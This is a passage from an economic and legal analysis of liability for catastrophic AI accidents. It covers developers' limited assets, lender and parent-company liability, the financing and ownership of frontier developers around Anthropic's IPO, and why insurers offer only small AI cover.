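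The developer's market value also changes with investors' expectations. If it fell to $150 billion because a rival released a better model, the owners would have less to lose and less reason to pay for the same precaution. A struggling company may therefore cut its spending on safety even if its technology is just as dangerous.

Owners can also reduce W deliberately, and raising L can lead them to do so. They can take money out as dividends, place a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets, or pledge property to lenders. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners who borrowed so heavily against their operating licences that accident victims found almost nothing to seize. When Congress was about to remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to put each tanker in a separate company. A Texas trader offered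 to own refiners' oil until delivery, and so carry the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

### Why a firm near insolvency may spend too much

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found an exception to Shavell's result. Shavell treated care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which does not use up money. A company's precautions usually do cost money, and money spent before an accident is not there for victims to claim afterwards. If a company owes more than it has, its owners minimise

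x + p(x)(W − x)

If a company could not pay for all the harm an accident would cause, a dollar spent on precautions costs its owners a full dollar when no accident happens and nothing when one does, because the victims would have taken that dollar anyway. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows that the expected cost of an extra dollar of precautions is therefore only one dollar minus the probability of an accident times one dollar. In effect, the victims subsidise the company's precautions, and a large enough subsidy can lead it to spend more than society would want.

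For example, suppose a company has $100 million and a 50% chance of causing $110 million of harm. It can spend $10 million on a precaution that reduces the chance to 42%. This prevents only $8.8 million of expected harm, less than its price. But without the precaution, the owners have a 50% chance of keeping $100 million, worth $50 million on average. With it, they have a 58% chance of keeping $90 million, worth $52.2 million on average, so they buy the precaution.

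The subsidy is very small when accidents are rare. In the earlier example, if an accident occurs despite the precaution, victims collect $200 million less because the developer has already spent it. The chance of that is 0.05%, so the subsidy is worth $100,000 a year. The owners would need another $125 million a year to make the precaution worthwhile.

Van 't Veld and colleagues narrow Beard's result further. They argue that sensible owners would pay themselves any spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the company for victims to take, so each dollar of precaution would again cost them a full dollar. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, conclude that overspending requires quite specific assumptions even in theory.

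*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) shows that owners never overspend on precautions that make a harm smaller but no less likely. They tend to spend too little on such precautions against a catastrophe, because they save nothing unless the harm falls below what they can lose.

### What investors will fund

A small chance of an enormous judgment does little to discourage investment. Investors subtract the expected cost of liability from the profits they hope for, but they can't lose more than they put in. Suppose they want an average return of 15% a year. If they see a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything to a judgment, they need a return of about 15.1% in the years without one. At a 1% chance they need about 16.2%, and at 5% about 21.1%. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, additional harm doesn't change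 these figures.

Smaller but more likely claims can matter more to a developer's owners than very large, unlikely ones. A 10% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment costs owners $1 billion a year on average, more than six times the cost of a 0.1% annual chance of losing $150 billion. Investors might reasonably worry more about copyright damages than about a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe would be far worse for everyone else.

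Investors may also demand a premium above the expected loss. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can largely ignore the risk that one of them loses a lawsuit, because gains and losses tend to average out. An AI disaster that sends the whole stock market down is different, because the investor's other shares would fall along with the developer's. Suppose investors count a dollar lost in such a crash as three ordinary dollars. In the earlier example, they would then value the precaution at $225 million a year instead of $75 million, and would want the developer to buy it.

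Nobody has good data on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so investors also have to decide how to treat a risk they cannot estimate. If they considered anything from 0.01% to 1% a year plausible, the expected yearly loss on a $150 billion stake would range from $15 million to $1.5 billion. A cautious investor might plan for the higher figure. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that insurers charge extra for this kind of uncertainty. He also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, an example of the winner's curse. Similarly, if investors disagree about the risk, those who worry least may pay the most for a developer's shares and so provide most of its funding.

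Limited losses also make risky projects more attractive than safe ones. Suppose a developer whose owners can lose at most $10 billion must choose between two models. The safe one earns $2 billion for certain. The risky one has a 90% chance of earning $4 billion and a 10% chance of earning nothing and causing $50 billion of harm.

- Society's average result from the risky model is a loss of $1.4 billion: a gain of $3.6 billion minus $5 billion of expected harm.
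- The owners' average result from it is a gain of $2.6 billion: the same $3.6 billion minus $1 billion, which is 10% of what they can lose.

The owners choose the risky model because it is worth more to them than the $2 billion from the safe one. They would choose it even if the possible harm were $500 billion. If they could lose the full $50 billion, they would choose the safe one. Shavell notes that banks face a similar temptation when the government insures their depositors without charging more for riskier lending. An expected government rescue would have the same effect on a developer.

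### Useful projects that liability can stop

Liability can also be too strong. A company pays for its accidents but receives only part of the value it creates, since its customers pay less than its products are worth to them and other people may benefit without paying. Suppose a model helps researchers find drugs and is worth $5 billion a year to patients beyond what they pay for it. The developer earns $500 million a year from the model, and the expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society's net gain is $4.5 billion a year. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $500 million a year and withdraw the model.

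Let s be the benefit to people other than the owners. The project is worthwhile for society if b + s exceeds x + p(x)L, but the owners count only b as a benefit. Heavy liability stops a worthwhile project when b is too small to cover the owners' expected payments but s is large enough to bring b + s above x + p(x)L.

Limited assets can offset this problem. If the owners of the drug model can lose only $150 billion in a $1 trillion accident, they count $150 million of expected harm instead of $1 billion and keep the model running. They are right to keep it running, but they still refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution worth $500 million. Letting victims bear part of the loss is therefore a poor way to reward useful inventions. A subsidy for the drug research could keep the model available without weakening the owners' reason to make it safe.

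The strength of this argument for lighter liability depends on whether the benefits that developers fail to capture are larger than the harms that they don't pay for. The blackout in the previous section would cause $90 billion of lost business that negligence law might leave uncompensated even if the developer could pay. If such harms are common, developers may already build too much. Competition also matters, because if a developer withdraws a model and a rival offers a similar one, the public keeps most of the benefit and most of the danger.

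Trout (2024) gives as one reason for capping liability that developers do not capture all the benefits of their work. He adds that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would mainly reduce activity, because spending on safety probably responds little to such large sums. In the worked example, however, the precaution becomes worthwhile under strict liability only at $400 billion. Whether a higher cap would improve safety depends on how much the precautions that developers have not yet taken would cost, which Trout does not estimate.

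Safety research can produce benefits that its funder doesn't capture. If one developer pays for a better way to test models and publishes it, rivals can use it for free. Trout (2025) lists this among the reasons to expect too little safety research, along with the race for customers and founders' overconfidence. A larger W would not remove any of them.

### Lenders who share the liability

Making a developer's lenders liable too would put more money at stake, but Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that lender liability can cause more accidents. A liable lender charges more interest to cover its own risk. The borrower then keeps less of its earnings, so it has less to lose in an accident and takes less care.

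Che and Spier illustrate this with a small-business owner who borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from driving. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort that costs them the equivalent of $18. That effort saves society $100 in expected harm, but the owner's gain from it depends on the lender's position.

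| The lender's position | Repayment due on the $300 loan | What the owner has left to lose | Owner's gain from the $18 effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 |
| Collects after victims | $333 | $167 | $16.70 |
| Also owes whatever the owner cannot pay | $389 | $111 | $11.10 |

The owner makes the effort to be careful only if the lender collects before the victims. The repayments in the table assume that the lender expects this effort. A liable lender that expected no effort would demand $500, which would leave the owner with nothing to lose.

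This result complicates the criticism of secured lending described earlier. For a loan of fixed size, putting lenders ahead of victims keeps interest low and makes the owner more careful. But if the owner instead borrows more, taking $500 against both the licence and the future earnings and spending the extra $200, victims would have nothing to collect and the owner would have no reason to be careful.

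Pitchford found that the best results came from making lenders liable for only part of the harm, or from requiring owners to put in more of their own money. His argument assumes that lenders cannot see how careful a borrower is. Shavell points out that a liable lender that can see this will insist on precautions. In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont (1997) modelled a bank that knows everything its borrower does, and found that the borrower's limited liability causes too much investment but not too little care.

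Che and Spier report that some of Pitchford's main results fail when lenders can use more flexible contracts. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) agreed that the harmful effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and can bargain hard. A bank financing a few very large data centres might fit that description better than one lending to thousands of taxi owners. The bank could demand audits of a developer's safety work, though it might struggle to judge them.

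### Harm beyond the reach of courts

The model so far assumes that courts award damages equal to the harm. If they would instead award D, the owners compare their spending with p(x) · min(D, W). In the version of the blackout caused by an attacker, the harm was $100 billion but the developer owed only $2 billion. Owners with $150 billion at stake would respond the same way as owners with $1 trillion. More capital or insurance would not make them more careful, because the damages rules limit what the developer owes.

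A developer may also escape a judgment, for example because nobody can trace an attack to its model. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should distinguish defendants who escape liability from those who cannot pay. The remedies differ. If a developer escaped liability for three accidents out of four, a court could restore its incentives by awarding four times the harm each time the developer was found liable. For a $10 billion accident, the award would be $40 billion, which owners with $150 billion at stake could pay. For a $1 trillion accident, multiplying the award would have no effect, because the owners could not pay even $1 trillion.

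After the most extreme disasters, there might be no working court, no surviving claimants or no money worth collecting. The owners would suffer too, which gives them a reason to avoid such a disaster, but liability would not add to that reason. Liability could still help indirectly if the same precautions also prevent accidents that courts can deal with. Suppose the $200 million precaution also cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by half a percentage point. That saves the owners an average of $250 million a year, so they would buy it even if they ignored the $1 trillion disaster. But liability would give them no reason to pay for a safeguard that helped only in the $1 trillion disaster if no court would survive to award damages.

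## Who finances the largest developers, and what would they lose?

Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone developers, and almost everything each company owns depends on the success of its AI models. Google, Meta and SpaceX build theirs inside groups that also earn money from advertising, social networks or rockets. After a serious accident, a stand-alone developer's value would probably fall just as the claims arrived. A group would still have other income, though claimants might not be able to reach it.

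Anthropic offers the best evidence because it has made its accounts public. On 26 October 2026 it published its registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its initial public offering followed on 18 November.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. Three months earlier, when it held almost the same amount, only two non-bank companies held more, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic expected to raise another $104.8 billion after fees from its IPO and a private sale of shares to technology companies, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).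 The total is about $237 billion, not counting what the company has earned or spent since September. That would be enough to pay a $10 billion judgment but not a $1 trillion one.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more money than it has. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments running to 2045. It may owe a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed sums, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). In the third quarter, it had $17 billion in revenue and a small operating loss. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months was mostly a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because investors' convertible notes (loans they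 can swap for shares) rose in value.

The commitments could reduce what victims collect if a developer goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can usually abandon a contract, and the supplier can then claim damages, normally as an unsecured creditor in the same class as people injured by the company's products. Suppose a developer in liquidation has $200 billion and owes victims $500 billion. If the victims were the only creditors, they would collect 40 cents on the dollar. If computing suppliers also claimed $300 billion, everyone would collect 25 cents, and the victims' total would fall from $200 billion to $125 billion. Suppliers must subtract from their claims what they earn by reselling the capacity, but an accident that frightened customers away from AI would leave suppliers with fewer buyers and larger claims.

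### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure in many headlines also includes stock options and other shares not yet issued. The table values the main holdings at $83 a share.

| Holder | Value of holding | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (14.7%) | $159 billion | No votes |
| Google (13.7%) | $149 billion | No votes |
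| Seven founders | about $20 billion each | 50.1% of shareholder votes |
| Buyers in the flotation | $81 billion | One vote a share |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |

The percentages come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and the founders' figure from the shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's stake is worth nearly 6% of Amazon's market value, and Google's is worth about 4% of that of its parent, Alphabet. Losing either stake would hurt its owner but not endanger it. Amazon had also paid far less than $159 billion for its stake. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and promised up to $20 billion more.

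Amazon also holds notes that would convert into about 1.56 billion more shares, worth $129 billion at the flotation price. Until they are converted, the notes are debt, and unless their terms set a different ranking, a bankruptcy court would rank them equally with victims' claims and ahead of shareholders. But at the conversion prices that Infobae gives, $2.09 or $5.05 a share, Amazon would have lent only $3 billion to $8 billion for those shares, so it would lose nearly all the notes' present value if Anthropic failed.

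Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in the private sale, also at $83. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. All seven sell computing power, chips or both. Venture investors hold large stakes too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Menlo Ventures turned about $1 billion into $14 billion and that ICONIQ Capital's stake had reached $17 billion.

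The founders' majority doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), it ends only if a large majority of the founders agree to give it up, or after a long transition once fewer than three of them remain. The trust owns no shares, so its trustees have no stake to protect and could put public safety ahead of profit. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

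### OpenAI and the larger groups

OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable accounts. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed a flotation to deal with safety concerns. OpenAI now plans one for 2027. When it reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, though later fundraising has probably reduced both shares. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has a small investment in OpenAI's closest rival as well.

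The groups have more to lose and more money to pay a judgment. Alphabet was worth $3.49 trillion on 16 November, and SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it floated in June. Meta's quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion is almost four times Anthropic's, but the Business Times notes that Meta's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter. A group that spends its income on data centres may have less cash to compensate victims than its revenue suggests.

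However, a claimant sues a particular company rather than its whole corporate group. Suppose a group worth $3.5 trillion owes $1 trillion for harm done by its AI model. If the company that built the model also owns the group's profitable businesses, victims could collect in full, because the shareholders would rather have the company pay than lose a business that would still be worth $2.5 trillion. If a subsidiary worth $50 billion built the model and nobody else is liable, victims collect at most $50 billion, and the group loses less than 2% of its value, apart from any damage to its reputation.

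In the previous section's example, a precaution costing $200 million a year paid for itself once the owners had $400 billion to lose. Anthropic's owners have almost three times that to lose, about $1.1 trillion at the flotation price, so they would buy the precaution. The owners of the group whose main company built the model would also buy it, but those who put the model in the $50 billion subsidiary would not. If Anthropic caused a disaster, the victims might still collect far less than $1.1 trillion, because most of that value comes from profits investors expect in later years, which might never arrive after a disaster.

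### When a parent or investor has to pay

Limited liability normally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's liabilities, unless a court disregards the separation between the companies or the parent took part in the wrong. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable for its own conduct if it ran the polluting operation. Approving a subsidiary's budget and setting its general policies are normal for a parent and do not count as running the operation.

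Victims of an AI group seem more likely to succeed by suing the parent over its own conduct than by asking a court to disregard the legal separation between parent and subsidiary. If the parent's executives ordered a release over the objections of the subsidiary's safety team, victims could argue that the parent was negligent. English law may go somewhat further. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British parent of a copper mine, partly because the parent had published safety and environmental standards for its subsidiaries and claimed to enforce them. This gives parents a reason not to supervise safety closely, since doing so makes them easier to sue.

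Creditors can also recover some of what a failing subsidiary paid to its parent. If the subsidiary paid a dividend while insolvent, for example, a bankruptcy trustee can usually demand the money back. Federal bankruptcy law covers such payments from the previous two years, and many state laws cover about the previous four. Creditors generally can't recover dividends that a healthy subsidiary paid five years before an accident.

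Amazon and Google are unlikely to be liable as Anthropic's shareholders. Neither has a vote, and NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round* (2025) reports that Amazon had no seat on the board. But both companies also resell Claude, as does Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Product liability can apply to every commercial seller of a defective product, not only its maker. Many states exempt sellers that did nothing wrong, but some remove the exemption when the maker cannot pay. Washington, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, is one of them. If a court treated Claude as a product, victims of a bankrupt Anthropic might have a claim against these three resellers, which are among the richest companies in the world. No court has yet decided such a case, and most victims of a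 cyberattack would struggle to show that a particular reseller supplied the model.

### Why large investors may want more safety, or less

Large investors have good reasons to want careful developers. A holder with $150 billion at stake can afford a team of experts to study Anthropic's safety tests, which wouldn't be worthwhile for someone with $1,000 of shares. Large investors also own other assets that an accident could damage. If an AI disaster cut the value of Amazon's other businesses by 5%, its shareholders would lose about $130 billion on top of the Anthropic stake. Limited liability does not cap the loss on those other businesses, which grows with the harm. An index fund that owns shares in every listed company is in a similar position.

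Suppliers that are also investors have a reason to want less safety testing than other owners do. Suppose a supplier owns 14% of a developer worth $1.1 trillion. If the developer shortened its safety tests, it could earn $2 billion more this year, after buying an extra $20 billion of computing from the supplier. The shorter tests would also add half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that wipes out the developer's value, which is an expected loss of $5.5 billion. The owners as a group would lose $3.5 billion on average, so they should refuse. The supplier's share of that net loss is about $0.5 billion, but if it keeps 30% of the extra computing sales as profit, it earns $6 billion and prefers the shorter tests.

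The actual sums are large enough to create such a conflict. According to figures from *The Wall Street Journal* that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has promised Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. But a cloud company that can sell all its computing to other customers gains little from pushing Anthropic to grow faster. Google also sells rival models and may benefit when Anthropic slows down. Microsoft, which owns stakes in two developers, would lose on both if an accident at one hurt the whole sector, but would lose much less if customers moved to the other.

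These investors have few formal means of making demands on Anthropic. Amazon and Google have no votes, and all the voting shares together carry 49.9% of the votes. The investors' influence comes from the money and computing that Anthropic still needs, and it will weaken if Anthropic can raise enough from the public. Lenders often bargain for stronger rights. The Business Times notes that a lender can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes, while a buyer of Anthropic's ordinary shares gets neither.

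Anthropic's founders make the decisions but hold only about an eighth of the shares, so they would bear about an eighth of the shareholders' losses. Each still has some $20 billion in a single company, which might make them more cautious than an investor with a thousand holdings. Meta's control is similarly concentrated, with Mark Zuckerberg owning about 14% of the company and casting about 61% of the votes. Anthropic's founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and many other early holders must wait up to six months. The wait gives them a reason to worry about an accident next spring, but a flaw that comes to light in 2030 would cost only those who still own shares then.

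### What the flotation shows

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors still placed about $500 billion of orders, according to Gulf News' *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to $83 a share*. Anthropic raised the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The shares closed their first day at about $97, up 17%, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

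Investors may think a catastrophe very unlikely. They may know that they can lose only their stakes, or expect the government to rescue the company. Or they may expect profits so large that the risk is worth taking. A simple valuation formula shows why the price fits all of these explanations:

V = C ÷ (r − g + q(1 − s))

Here V is the company's value, C its first-year profit, r the yearly return investors require and g the yearly growth in profit. Each year there is a chance q of an accident that would destroy the shareholders' investment, and s is the fraction of its value that a rescue would save for them. The table keeps V at $1.1 trillion and assumes that r is 10% and g is 5%.

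| Yearly chance of a ruinous accident | Value saved by a rescue | First-year profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | $55 billion |
| 0.1% | None | $56 billion |
| 1% | None | $66 billion |
| 5% | None | $110 billion |
| 5% | 80% | $66 billion |

An investor who sees no danger and expects $55 billion of profit would pay the same price as one who fears a 5% yearly chance of ruin and expects $110 billion, so the price alone cannot show how much profit or risk investors expect. The profits in every row are also far larger than any Anthropic has earned, so most of the disagreement among investors is probably about growth. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin lowers the company's value by about $22 billion if expected profits stay the same. Between early October and the flotation, estimates of Anthropic's value, counting unissued shares, fell from as much as $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion as AI stocks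 slid. A change that large could easily hide the effect of a shift in investors' view of catastrophic liability.

Limited liability, unlike the other explanations, means that shareholders need to consider only the chance that a disaster ruins the company, not the size of the harm. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin costs Anthropic's shareholders $1.1 billion a year on average, however large the disaster. This affects the share price only if investors think such an accident is likely enough to matter. Even the chance hardly matters in the most extreme case because, as thezvi points out, shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor gains nothing by switching between them.

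Anthropic's borrowing costs are some evidence that lenders aren't counting on a government rescue. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and thezvi reports that its lower-ranking debt seemed to yield around 8.5%. If lenders were confident that the government would always pay Anthropic's debts, they would accept a rate close to the government's own. They might still expect help after a national disaster but not after an ordinary business failure. Even a rescue might not protect shareholders. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything.

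Investors learned little from the warnings. Dario Amodei had already given public estimates of the chance of disaster, and companies usually list many risks before going public, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later claim they were misled. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the economist Jay Ritter notes that long lists are common. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. That cost is what matters for pricing a share, so the share price is a poor guide to the danger to everyone else.

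The flotation price also overstates investors' general optimism. The shares on offer were a small part of the company, about 6% before Anthropic enlarged the sale, so a minority of enthusiastic buyers could set the price, and those who thought the risk too high could stay away. The technology companies in the private sale may have accepted a higher price because Anthropic buys their products.

Later price movements could better distinguish the explanations. If Congress capped AI developers' liability and Anthropic's shares jumped, investors must have expected it to face some liability. If a serious accident at another developer barely moved Anthropic's shares, investors probably either consider Anthropic safer or expect little liability.

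### The 2025 funding round

An earlier test came in September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same weeks that it settled a copyright suit brought by authors for $1.5 billion. Euro2day's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had first discussed raising $5 billion, then $10 billion, but demand was strong enough for more. The round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about three times its March valuation of $61.5 billion.

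The maximum statutory damages for the works in the settlement were $72 billion, more than the company had been worth six months earlier. Investors competed to put in money even though the suit was public and a trial was only months away. This suggests that the threat of ruinous damages does not always deter investors.

Investors may still have taken the threat of the lawsuit into account. Anthropic announced an agreement in principle to settle in late August, a week before it announced the funding, so the largest possible award was already unlikely. Its yearly revenue rate had also grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion since January, which could by itself explain a much higher valuation. Investors might have paid even more without the lawsuit, but nobody can check.

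Without the new money, the $1.5 billion settlement would have been a heavy burden for a company with about $5 billion of yearly revenue and large computing bills. Further fundraising could bring forward the next instalment. According to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), it is due on 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes first. A developer can pay for past harm by selling shares when investors expect enough growth, but after a catastrophe this would work only if investors still believed in its future profits.

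## How much AI liability can insurers cover, and what limits it?

At the end of 2026, insurers could pay only a small part of a very large judgment against a frontier developer. The largest known policy for AI risks covers at most $300 million, or 3% of a $10 billion judgment. Insurers have the money to offer more, but a policy large enough to matter in a catastrophe could cost many times its expected payout.

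### What developers have bought

OpenAI holds the $300 million policy, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) adds that the broker Aon arranged it. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. OpenAI may have bought more coverage since then. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said at the time of the report that insurers were not yet willing and able to put enough money at risk to cover companies that build frontier models.

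Developers pay for what insurance doesn't cover with their own money, which is known as self-insurance. OpenAI considered using some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has already had to use its own money because its insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

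Both companies have also looked into setting up their own captive insurers. CSIS objects that captives don't enlarge the insurance market, but they can still help victims if a developer goes bankrupt. If the developer has kept $5 billion in the bank, victims share that money with suppliers and other creditors. If it has put the $5 billion into a captive that covers injury claims, the captive would normally have to pay those claims before the developer's other creditors could get any of the money.

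Specialist AI policies have much lower limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and CSIS puts specialist insurers' highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer would need 200 policies of $50 million to cover a $10 billion judgment. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". He has a reason to stress unmet demand, but Aon and Marsh, the two brokers quoted in these reports, describe the same shortage. A small policy may still be worth buying because it shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the model and will risk money on it.

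Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News. It did not give a figure in that warning. Anthropic also said that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, according to National Law Review, which would be a problem for ordinary claims as well as catastrophes.

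### Cover for businesses that use AI

Businesses that use AI need lower coverage limits than the companies that build it, and they have more choice of insurance. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Cowbell, another insurer, plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. The policy covers AI agents that exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe answers, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

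Most insurance for AI losses comes from older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk. For example, if a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and the customer falls ill, the restaurant's general liability insurer would probably have to pay, because the policy covers accidental injuries and doesn't mention chatbots. The insurer would never have charged for that risk. If the wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to side with the policyholder (Trout 2025).

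Silent cover also has gaps. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance. According to CSIS, the association found full cover in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover in another nine. This count exaggerates the problem, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that traditional policies should cover many AI losses, including crashes by self-driving vehicles and discrimination by hiring software.

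### Exclusions and Marsh's objection

Insurers are preparing to remove silent cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content). National Law Review describes three forms.

| Verisk form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, such as libel |
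| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

With CG 40 48 in its policy, the restaurant would still be covered for the sick customer's claim but not for a claim that its chatbot libelled a rival, while CG 40 47 would exclude both. CG 35 08 would hurt a developer most, because nearly everything it sells is generative AI.

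Few policies seem to have changed so far. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* calls their use limited. AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's exclusion forms, but AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover just because a claimant alleged that AI had played a part.

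Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. He argues that for many risks nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, if a lorry on a route planned by AI hits a cyclist, an exclusion could lead to a dispute over whether the route, the driver or the brakes caused the accident. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few claims so far.

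Insurers reply that without exclusions they must either cover a risk they haven't priced or turn away businesses that use AI. Marsh has the better argument about accidents like the lorry's, which insurers have priced for decades. Its argument is weaker for a fault in one model that harms thousands of businesses on the same day, and a low number of past claims is little evidence that this risk is small. Studer himself accepts that AI agents may create new kinds of risk. Insurers could exclude only simultaneous failures of a shared model, which would avoid most disputes over ordinary accidents but leave businesses without cover for the largest losses.

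### Why insurers keep their limits low

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but the record of AI losses is short and uneven. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The insurance economist Martin Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. He warns that wider use of AI and changes in reporting explain part of the increase, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Even good records would soon be out of date, because the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

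Insurers may have no record of catastrophes to work from. Suppose five developers had each operated for four years without one. Even if each had a 10% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in those 20 company-years. An insurer would need about 600 company-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.5%.

Correlated losses, in which one cause hits many policyholders at once, are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and every business has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 150, so it can plan on spending roughly $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and the only danger is a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out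 of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has to be ready to pay $10 billion.

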